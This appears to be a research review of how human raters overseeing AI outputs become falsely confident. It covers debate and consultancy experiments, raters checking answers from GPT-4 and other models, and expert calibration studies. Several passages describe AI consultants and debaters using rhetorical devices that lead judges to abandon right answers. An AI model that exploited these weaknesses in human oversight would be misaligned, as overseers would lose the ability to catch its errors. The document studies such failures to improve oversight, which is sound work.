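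### Consultants who raise confidence without raising accuracy

People who assess real claims often already have an opinion about them, unlike judges of an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge whether specific claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, played the debaters or the consultant for three rounds. Judges gave a verdict and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after those rounds.

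Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The final Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges' confidence after a consultancy was less accurate than that. Judges were overconfident in both protocols, especially when their confidence was above 80%.

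Among judges with mainstream views who gave a wrong verdict both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate.

Consultants also created new errors. When a wrong consultant contradicted a judge who had started out right, the judge gave up the right answer in 51% of 140 sessions. When a right consultant contradicted a judge who had started out wrong, the judge switched to the right answer in 75% of 83 sessions. Judges therefore lost about 71 right answers and gained about 62. They switched more often when the consultant was right, but there were fewer of those sessions. Across both groups, judges adopted the opposing consultant's answer about 60% of the time, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance.

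The same study offers some evidence on whether confident errors are harder to correct:

| Confidence in a wrong first verdict | Corrected by the end of a debate | Corrected by the end of a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 41.9% |

After a full debate, two-thirds of the strongly confident errors remained, compared with 38% of the errors made with low confidence. Rahman and colleagues tested the differences between protocols but not this trend, so it is only suggestive. It would matter for oversight because confident errors may be less likely to get a second check, and also less likely to be corrected when the same person looks again.

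In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a similar result for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Participants chose between two statements about a technology that most people know little about, such as quantum computing or supersonic aircraft, and chose again after a debate or a consultancy.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before and after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
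| Mean confidence (0 to 100), before and after | 58.2 → 67.9 | 57.4 → 73.4 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.4% | 22.5% |

Consultancy raised people's confidence more than debate did, but it did not improve their accuracy. The accuracy comparison somewhat overstates debate's advantage, because the debate group happened to start below 50% and had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The changes in people's answers are more informative. People corrected wrong answers about equally often in both groups, but about five times as many abandoned right answers in the consultancy group.

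### How often the surest judges are right

An overseer who must decide which verdicts to recheck needs to know how accurate the most confident ones are. Four of the five studies give a figure for verdicts reached after a debate:

| Debates | All verdicts right | Threshold for a confident verdict | Share of verdicts above the threshold | Confident verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, hidden story | 84% | 95% | not reported | 88% |
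| AI debaters, hidden story | 88% | 75% | 65% | 94% |
| AI debaters, technologies | 61.3% | 85 out of 100 | 27.6% | 75.0% |
| AI debaters, detective stories | about 52% | 6 out of 7 | 29% | under 50% |

The technology debates come from Carro and colleagues. The figures combine judges from the debate experiment with others who went on to deliberate in groups, so they don't cover all 507 people in the study. High confidence was informative, since verdicts below the threshold were right only about 56% of the time, little better than chance. Even so, a quarter of the most confident verdicts were wrong. Raising the confidence threshold from 75 to 85 increased accuracy by only one percentage point, from 74.0%.

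The detective debates come from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also from October 2026. Judges' confidence in these debates did not indicate whether they were right. Each of the 369 judges read one written debate between AI advocates who accused different suspects of a minor crime, such as stealing a necklace. The judges never saw the story the debate was about. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: professional-sounding jargon, a logical fallacy, an extra supporting argument, or repeated returns to its opening point. The device helped the side accusing the real culprit about as often as it helped the other side.

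On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant. The researchers used only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction.

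Of the 107 judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7, fewer than half were right. Judges overall were right only about 52% of the time, so the result shows that high confidence didn't help identify the right verdicts, but it doesn't establish that confident judges did worse than the rest.

A less prominent result is more relevant to the harm done by confident errors. Among judges of manipulated debates, each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of having chosen the side with the device, so a judge at 7 had about twice the odds of a judge at 3. If this is right, confident verdicts follow superficial features more than doubtful ones do, so they would do extra harm as training labels. But the result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and is one of many exploratory comparisons, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

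### Why the two studies disagree

The rhetorical devices don't explain the low accuracy in the detective debates. The 72 judges who read a debate without any device were right about 51% of the time, practically the same as the others. Each device favoured the truth about as often as not, so it could change individual verdicts without changing average accuracy. The devices may still help explain why confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, because they could have made judges sure for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Seventy-two judges are too few to tell whether confidence would have been a better guide without them.

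The difference between the tasks is a more convincing explanation. In Carro and colleagues' study, an advocate of the false side might have to argue that reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed, while the opponent could point to Concorde. A judge who remembered Concorde had a good reason to be confident. In the detective debates, both sides worked from the same facts but interpreted them differently, and some of the cases could be misleading. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% for one story and 29% for another.

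Such a mixture of stories can hide a relationship between confidence and accuracy. If judges feel surest when they side with the more obvious suspect, the surest judges will tend to be right in stories where that suspect did it and wrong in stories where someone else did. Confidence will then seem unrelated to accuracy when averaged over both kinds of story. This is a guess about the detective debates, but it matters for oversight because a fluent model's errors often occur where the obvious reading is wrong.

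The paper points out that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story always used the same order, and that side spoke first in exactly the two stories on which judges did best. Four stories are too few to show whether the order or the difficulty of the stories made the difference.

The confidence scales also differ, so we can't tell which group was more overconfident. Even Carro and colleagues' scale, which runs from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", isn't strictly a probability. But the two thresholds select similar shares of the verdicts, 27.6% and 29%. Both studies therefore compare a similar share of their most confident verdicts with the rest, and that comparison doesn't require the numbers on the two scales to mean the same thing.

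Small samples make both results imprecise. If Carro and colleagues' pool consists of the 92 judges in the debate experiment and the 127 who deliberated with other people, about 60 verdicts passed the threshold and about 15 of those were wrong. Chance could then shift the 75% by about 11 points in either direction. The margin for the 107 confident judges of detective debates is about 9 points. The gap between the two results is more than 25 points, which is too large to be due to chance alone.

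Each person in both studies also judged only one debate, so some of the most confident verdicts come from people who would have chosen a high number for any question. This obscures the relationship between confidence and accuracy. An employer who keeps the same raters for months could avoid this problem by learning how often each rater is right when they give a confidence of 85.

Asking judges for their reasons may be more useful than asking how confident they are. In the detective debates, judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Much of this difference could come from the stories, because physical evidence featured mostly in the two easy ones. In the stolen necklace story, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who didn't. In the other easy story, judges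 who cited it did slightly worse than those who didn't. Recognising manipulation helped less. The 88 judges who could say afterwards which side had used a manipulative device had chosen that side less often than the other judges did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit.

### Votes and discussion among judges

To test confidence-weighted voting, Carro and colleagues took 216 judges who had read the same debates and sorted them after the fact into 72 groups of three. A simple majority was right in 62.5% of the groups, and a confidence-weighted vote was right in 65.3%.

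In a group of three, weighting votes by confidence changes the outcome only when one judge outweighs the other two. The 2.8-point difference corresponds to two groups out of 72, so judges who overruled a majority were right slightly more often than wrong. There is no sign that the weighting did harm here, but the difference is far too small to show that it beats an ordinary vote. Both methods scored about 20 points higher than the same groups' votes before the debate, so nearly all the improvement came with the debate.

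Voting works less well if the judges share the same misleading information, so a second opinion from someone who has listened to the same consultant may help very little. When Khan and colleagues took repeated verdicts from an AI judge and used the majority, errors fell by 19% in debates but rose slightly in consultancies.

Group discussion affected judges much as a consultant did. After reading a debate, 127 of Carro and colleagues' participants discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their mean confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Participants who instead exchanged arguments with two AI models gained 5 points of confidence and 3 points of accuracy, but the accuracy gain could easily have been due to chance. Developers who want to use confidence to choose which verdicts to recheck should probably record it before raters talk to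 each other.

### From these judges to working raters

These experiments used questions with known answers, which researchers need in order to tell when a confident verdict is wrong, but this requirement limited the questions they could ask. Every judge chose between two answers, and in a debate an opponent argued for the alternative. A rater who grades an open-ended report or a long program isn't given a set of possible answers, and may feel sure because no one raised the right objection. Debate might help by supplying that objection, but these experiments didn't test it on open-ended work.

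Hiding the story from judges also creates only one kind of disadvantage, a lack of information. Carro and colleagues describe the results of earlier debate experiments as mixed. Debate has tended to help when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and has helped less reliably when their only advantage was greater ability.

The judges were not typical raters either. Most of Carro and colleagues' participants, and all the judges of detective debates, did the task only once. Michael and colleagues' judges learned the right answer after every debate, which raters of new AI outputs seldom do. Khan and colleagues' judges were most like working raters, because they had weeks of practice and no feedback after their initial training. Their confident verdicts were also the most reliable, although the debaters' accurate quotations and the choice of unambiguous questions may explain this as much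 as the judges' practice does.

Finally, consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas models in ordinary use are usually right. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use, because the model argues for the answer it prefers. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, judges accepted about 40% of wrong answers and 88% of right ones, so about 31% of the answers they accepted were wrong. If judges behaved the same way with a model that is right 90% of the time, about 5% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. But a rater who has just read nine good answers has much less reason to be suspicious than a judge who knows that the consultant may well be lying. The rater may therefore accept more than 40% of wrong answers, and with greater confidence.

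## What happens when raters research an answer they have already read

Unlike judges in the debate experiments, who couldn't look anything up, working raters often can, and they can also question the model or spend longer on a difficult answer. These checks should correct raters' false certainty if it comes only from a lack of time or evidence. But raters usually start checking after they have read the model's answer, and they often have good reason to trust the model.

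The position of raters who research an answer they have already read resembles open consultancy, in which a model argues for the answer it prefers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws a similar comparison between a judge in a consultancy and a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The most direct evidence comes from two studies by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*. The model's answers were right 75% of the time in both studies, and participants knew only that it was right more often than not. The original definition of open consultancy includes training the model to persuade. The model in these studies had no special training of that kind, so one trained to win approval might have misled people more.

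### Questioning the model

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they stated a probability for each option, questioned GPT-3.5, and then stated new probabilities. They learned from the instructions how to cross-examine the model, such as by resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether it contradicted itself. They spent about seven minutes on each question and couldn't use outside sources.

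Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%. But the model alone was right 75% of the time when asked directly, so people would have done better to accept those answers.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them (38%) got it right. Their overall accuracy implies that they also failed to accept about 18% of the model's right answers. Since right answers were three times as common as wrong ones, doubting the model improves accuracy only if people reject its wrong answers at more than three times the rate they reject its right ones. Their ratio was about two. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19. An overseer may still prefer sceptical raters if approving a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

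Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had overcome a wrong answer. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the right option this time. In another 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from what it told them. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer would offer fewer clues.

The conversations also made people more confident in wrong answers. People's belief in the model's answer rose by an amount that would take someone from 50% to 82% when the answer was right, and from 50% to 69% when it was wrong.

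### Better at catching errors, with a worse Brier score

Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each option, before they questioned it. Reading these arguments made them defer to the model less. On average, their belief in its answer rose by an amount that would take someone from 50% to 74%, compared with 50% to 83% for people who hadn't read the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, but the planned test found no significant benefit.

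Yet the group that read both arguments had the worse Brier score, 0.376 versus 0.329. Both groups were right about 70% of the time, so scores this high almost certainly come from adding the squared gaps for both options, which doubles them. On the scale used for the 1,000 invented ratings, the scores would be 0.188 and 0.165.

A group can catch more errors and still have a worse (higher) Brier score, because the score also penalises people for being too unsure when they are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. One rater accepts every answer with 75% confidence and scores 0.188. A more sceptical rater rejects 8 of the 25 wrong answers but also 8 of the 75 right ones, and so is also right 75 times. If the sceptic states 60% confidence each time, the score is 0.75 × 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.21. The sceptic caught 8 errors that the first rater missed but scores worse,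 because 60% is too low for someone who is right 75% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. The groups were about equally accurate, but people who hadn't read both arguments had better Brier scores because they trusted the model more and it was usually right. The researchers warn that this difference may not appear under other conditions. The group that read both arguments may still be more useful to an overseer who mainly wants to catch the model's errors.

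### Twenty minutes of web research

In the second study, people had more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a small version of the task, and paid them $17.50 per question. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. For one question, they had to choose which of two Lojban sentences, differing by a single word, better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry."

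For each question, participants stated a probability, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and stated a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The research questions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 answers GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, those with the research questions did slightly but significantly worse, perhaps because they followed poor leads.

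Web research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, on average, even when the answer was wrong. The 39 people in a second wave also became more confident in the wrong answers, though they earned an extra $15 for every right answer and could research for longer, which few did.

The participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since their belief rose less when GPT-4 was wrong. But they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer without research, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

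### Confirmation bias and other explanations

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. An argument about hearsay evidence, for example, might describe the rule and its exceptions correctly but apply the wrong exception. A rater who looks up each statement will find most of them confirmed and may feel surer of the conclusion without having checked whether that exception applies.

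Participants' accounts fit this explanation. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the shorter published version of the work, quotes people who had become surer of a wrong answer. One found nothing that specifically disputed the AI and concluded it must be right. Another barely understood the legal question and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

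Some of this reasoning is sound. Suppose a rater thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and a search would expose 40% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing wrong, the rater's confidence should rise to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6), or 83%. Even an unbiased rater will therefore become more confident in 60% of the wrong answers. But confidence in the other 40% will fall to zero, so the rater's average confidence in wrong answers will drop from 75% to 50%. People who correctly judge how much their searches can reveal will, on average, become less confident in wrong answers. The participants became more confident, so they probably overestimated how likely their searches were to expose a mistake.

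That could be confirmation bias, but it could also happen without any preference for the AI's answer. People may not have realised how little they could learn about specialised subjects like surgery or evidence law in 20 minutes. The easiest sources to find may also have pointed to the wrong option, which might be why GPT-4 chose it. With only 12 wrong answers in the study, a few misleading topics could have a large effect.

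Web research can strengthen false beliefs even when no AI is involved. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. People with lower digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

To isolate confirmation bias, researchers would have to compare how confidence changes when people research the same questions with and without first reading the AI's answer. Asking people for a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer did not prevent the effect, and those initial estimates don't show what people would have concluded from research alone.

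### Ten people who never saw the answer

Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people who researched the 48 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the other participants. If the result is reliable, reading a usually correct answer and argument before doing research adds almost nothing to accuracy.

Ten people are too few to establish that. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so the average for a large group of similar people could plausibly be from about 64% to 82%. The researchers also didn't assign people to this group at random or plan the comparison in advance. They report the group's accuracy but not how its confidence changed, so their results don't show whether reading the AI's answer caused the false certainty.

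The ten people's scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%, worse than 98% of them. By contrast, the standard deviation was only 4 points among people who saw GPT-4's answers without the research questions. Luck alone would have produced about 6 points if each of them had independently had a 74% chance of getting any question right. They must therefore have tended to get the same questions right and wrong, as they would if they mostly followed GPT-4's answers.

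A second rater from such a group will often make the same mistake. The AI's answer may also help weak researchers while holding back strong ones, though testing that would require a much larger comparison.

### Deferring only when you don't know

An experiment that Bowman and colleagues published in 2022 had seemed more encouraging. People who talked to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than the model or people working alone. Participants described strategies such as cross-examining the model, which suggested they could tell when it was wrong.

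Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a less favourable explanation for the results on the factual questions. People often seem to have answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Accuracy in the original experiment was highest when people sent no messages.

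A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone detecting an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 55%. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't. With this strategy, their combined accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%. The advantage over the model disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

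However, the number of messages is only indirect evidence. People probably ask more about harder questions, and would get more of those wrong even if cross-examination helped. The same experiment included a reading task in which people had five minutes with a story too long to finish in that time, so they could seldom have known the answer beforehand. On that task, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy. The reanalysis weakens the claim that people were good at catching the model's errors, but it doesn't show that they never caught any.

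### Evidence with and without the AI's verdict

If the AI's conclusion biases the search, raters might do better with the evidence alone. Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2023). Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The workers were split into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw either ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, an explanation from GPT-3.5 that gave a verdict, a pair of contrasting explanations (one for each verdict), or the passages together with the single explanation. The single explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

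| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where the single explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Contrasting explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and single explanation | 87% | 43% |

People were about equally accurate overall with passages (73%) and with single explanations (74%), but they took two and a half minutes per claim with passages and one minute with explanations. When the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than people who had no help. Contrasting explanations removed most of that harm but lowered accuracy where the single explanation was right.

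The group that saw both passages and an explanation most resembled raters who research an answer they have already read. They spent as long on each claim as people who saw only the passages, so they apparently read the evidence. Still, when the explanation was wrong, their accuracy was 43%, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. Each figure is based on only about 70 verdicts, so the difference could be due to chance.

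Reading evidence didn't make people doubt their wrong verdicts. Si and colleagues converted confidence to a scale from 0 to 1, and people who had help averaged above 0.6 even when they were wrong. They were more confident with passages than with explanations alone, whether their verdicts were right or wrong. Better evidence can therefore reduce errors caused by a misleading explanation while making people more confident in the errors that remain.

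A larger test at Google DeepMind supports the case for showing evidence without a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online raters to use web research to check sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker also searched the web, and different groups of raters saw different parts of its output. The comparison covered 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low.

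When raters saw only the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences it had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, their accuracy was 64%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no harm. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

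Extra effort did not stop the fact-checker's mistakes from misleading raters. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus worth an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. On the sentences the fact-checker had misjudged, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61% to 67%, a barely significant gain. Raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were still significantly less accurate on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

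Practice helped more. In a later round, raters from the same pool were right 83% of the time without help, up from 75%. The quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, lowered it overall. The experiment can't show whether practice also reduced false certainty, because the researchers collected confidence ratings but didn't analyze them.

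*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, did record confidence. It asked people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles; 30% of the details were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some the three most relevant paragraphs, and some an AI explanation. People with the paragraphs checked faster than people with the full article, and about as accurately. Explanations also saved time, but people who relied on them missed more errors while remaining highly confident.

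The models in these experiments were far weaker than the best current ones. Raters now would see fewer wrong answers, but the remaining errors may be harder to catch by searching online. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which an oversight method did better than open consultancy.

### Deciding which answers to check

In most of these experiments, the researchers told people to check every answer. Outside the laboratory, people must decide which answers are worth checking, and false certainty can keep them from checking at all. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people a chatbot that was wrong half the time and logged the websites they visited while answering six questions. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots,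 and less on the answer itself.

Consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not. People chose when to search and may have done so mostly on questions they found hard, so this result doesn't show that searching was useless.

Showing people how uncertain a model is can direct their checking towards its wrong answers. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw no uncertainty information checked wrong answers about as often as right ones. When the system displayed its uncertainty about the output as a whole, people reported searching the internet for 40% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, which still left nearly half of the wrong answers with no reported search.

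Jain and colleagues accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict on a sentence when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of human raters for the rest. This raised accuracy over all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% for the fact-checker alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters could see its search results and quotations. The method doesn't depend on raters noticing their own mistakes, but it requires an AI whose confidence is well calibrated, and it leaves the AI's confident errors unchecked.

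## Confident error among experts

The people in Recchia and colleagues' experiments checked answers about surgery and evidence law without training in either field. Hiring surgeons and lawyers instead will reduce mistakes, but an overseer also needs to know how confident experts are when they are wrong and whether they ever discover their mistakes. Psychologists studied both issues long before language models existed, mostly by having people answer questions themselves rather than grade someone else's answers.

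### Certainty, knowledge and difficulty

*Knowing with Certainty*, published in 1977 by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, reports experiments in which people answered general-knowledge questions and stated how sure they were, in some cases as odds. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been wrong about once in a hundred answers, but they were wrong about a quarter of the time. They trusted their judgments enough to stake money on them.

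These were ordinary people, so we can't infer much about specialists from the result. The same year, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff studied whether people who know more are better judges of how much they know. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions and among people who performed poorly. It shrank as questions got easier, and on very easy ones people were underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect, and it arises because confidence changes less than accuracy when difficulty changes.

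The hard–easy effect limits how much expertise improves calibration. Specialists may be well calibrated on routine questions because they find them easy. If developers save their experts for the outputs that nobody else can judge, the experts will mostly face questions that are hard even for them, and they are likely to be overconfident on those.

### Physicians on easier and harder cases

In a 2013 experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases online, two easier and two harder. They received each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and definitive test results. After each stage, they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

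| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Mean confidence (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 |

From the easier cases to the harder ones, the physicians' accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points, but their confidence fell by less than one point out of 10. If we read a rating of 7.2 as 72%, they were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 points on the harder ones. The ratings aren't strictly probabilities, but 6.4 out of 10 still seems too high for the harder cases, where the physicians were right once in 17 attempts.

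Before they saw the definitive results, the physicians said what further help they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion or reference materials. Those who were more confident requested fewer tests, so their confidence influenced whether they looked for evidence that might have corrected them. But the physicians asked for reference materials more often on the harder cases, so they may have noticed the difficulty without lowering their confidence much. A rater's wish to look something up might be worth recording alongside the stated confidence.

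The 5.8% comes from only two hard cases, so it depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose. The wider literature is more mixed. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviewed 77 studies of diagnosis, 33 of which analysed calibration. Confidence often did not match accuracy. Clinicians tended to be overconfident on complex cases, but some studies found trainees underconfident. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, most of which used written cases. In one study, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

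### Fewer errors, but no less confident ones

Average overconfidence can hide how confident experts are when they are wrong. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared experts with nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their right answers, but they were at least as confident as the nonexperts in their wrong ones. According to a summary by the John Templeton Foundation, the experts may have been less overconfident because they got more answers right.

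A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose nonexperts get 50% of questions right, with an average confidence of 70% when right and 65% when wrong. Their overall confidence is 67.5%, so they are overconfident by 17.5 points. Experts get 80% right, with an average confidence of 85% when right and 70% when wrong. Their overall confidence is 82%, only 2 points too high. The experts look almost perfectly calibrated on average, yet they are more confident than the nonexperts when they are wrong.

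Rechecking only doubtful verdicts removes a smaller share of errors when a larger share of them are confident. Suppose novices make 400 errors in 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them confident, while experts make 150, 75 of them confident. If an overseer sends the doubtful verdicts to a second check that catches 80% of their errors, 160 of the novices' errors remain and 90 of the experts'. The experts are still the better choice, but the check removed 60% of the novices' errors and only 40% of the experts', so an overseer with expert raters has more reason to recheck some confident verdicts too.

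Evidence on medical experience is more mixed. One study measured the confidence of students, residents and faculty physicians by how likely they would be to seek help with a diagnosis. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the agreement between confidence and correctness was 0.35 for students, 0.23 for residents and 0.29 for faculty. Where the two disagreed, students were overconfident in 25% of cases, residents in 41% and faculty in 36%. In every group, most mismatches were therefore correct diagnoses that the participants doubted.

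Experience brings some benefits. In several studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, experienced clinicians were better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence, and less prone to read neutral information as support for their diagnosis. In another study, experienced clinicians were no more accurate at first than less experienced colleagues, but they were more willing to change their minds and ask for more information. Other studies found that calibration didn't improve with experience.

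The review suggests that clinicians' accuracy depends more on knowledge and on how well they gather and interpret information, while their confidence depends more on years of practice and on how much information there is. Clinicians in one study became more confident when they received extra information with no diagnostic value. Clinicians also find it hard to ignore a diagnosis suggested early, and they consider fewer alternatives after receiving one. A misleading patient history led both novices and experienced clinicians to the wrong diagnosis, while their confidence stayed fairly high. Anyone who grades an AI answer also starts from a suggested conclusion, often with a lot of accompanying text.

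### Why people are surest of the popular answer

Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, has shown how confidence can diverge from accuracy even when people aren't careless. In a 1975 experiment, people matched pairs of foreign words with their English meanings, deciding for example which of "chou" and "mei" means "beautiful". Although they had never heard of some of the languages, they were right 58% of the time. Their accuracy rose with their confidence, from 54% at the lowest confidence rating to 66% at the highest.

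Nobody could have known these answers, so Koriat suspected that confidence depended on whatever made a translation appealing to most people. The appealing translation was usually right. The following year, Koriat used many pairs for which most people choose the wrong translation. On those pairs, people were more confident when they were wrong.

Koriat (2008) repeated the test with general knowledge in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*. Forty-one psychology students answered 105 two-option questions, many of them deliberately misleading, and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Koriat then sorted the questions by whether a clear majority had chosen the right answer, the wrong answer, or neither. The correlation in the table would be 1 if a person were always surer of right answers than of wrong ones, and −1 if they were always less sure.

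| Questions | Number | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 35 | −3 | 0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | +12 | 0.04 |
| Most people wrong | 13 | +46 | −0.24 |

On the misleading questions, the few students who chose the right answer were less confident than the many who chose the wrong one. An overseer who rechecked only the low-confidence verdicts on such questions would mostly recheck correct ones.

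The better-informed half of the students got 63% of the answers right, and the other half got 53%. The better-informed half was overconfident by about 9 points, compared with about 15 for the other half, but both halves were surer of the popular answer whether or not it was right. Well-informed students aren't specialists, and a specialist may know precisely which popular beliefs in a field are false. But specialists with similar training may also share mistakes, and they could then be too confident in wrong answers that are popular among them.

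Koriat's explanation is that people judge an answer partly by how quickly and consistently they arrive at it. Students chose popular answers faster, and were more confident in answers they had chosen fast. On most questions quick answers tend to be right, so speed is a sensible guide. On the misleading questions quick answers were wrong more often than slow ones, but students still trusted them more. Koriat (2024), in *Subjective Confidence as a Monitor of the Replicability of the Response*, concludes that confidence reflects how reliably a person makes the same choice, and only indirectly whether the choice is right.

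The pattern also appears outside general knowledge. Koriat (2011) found it in visual judgments, and other researchers found it when people judged whether the conclusions of syllogisms, which are short logical arguments, follow. Judging syllogisms is closer to rating because people evaluate an argument that someone else has supplied.

These results also affect how to interpret agreement among raters. If three specialists all approve an output with 95% confidence, their agreement and their confidence can both come from the same feature of the output, so they may not be separate reasons to accept it.

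### Two conditions for trusting expert intuition

Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which intuition failed, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition often worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agree on when to trust it. The environment must have stable relationships between observable cues and what turns out to be true, and the person must have had prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

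Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions to a fair degree. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviews revealed a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first condition. In one 15-year project, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

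Kahneman and Klein advise against using a person's confidence to judge whether an intuition is sound. A skilled intuition feels the same to the person having it as a lucky or mistaken one. Confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, so people can be very confident in conclusions based on flimsy, repetitive evidence. A long AI answer that draws many consistent conclusions from one false premise is a good example of such evidence.

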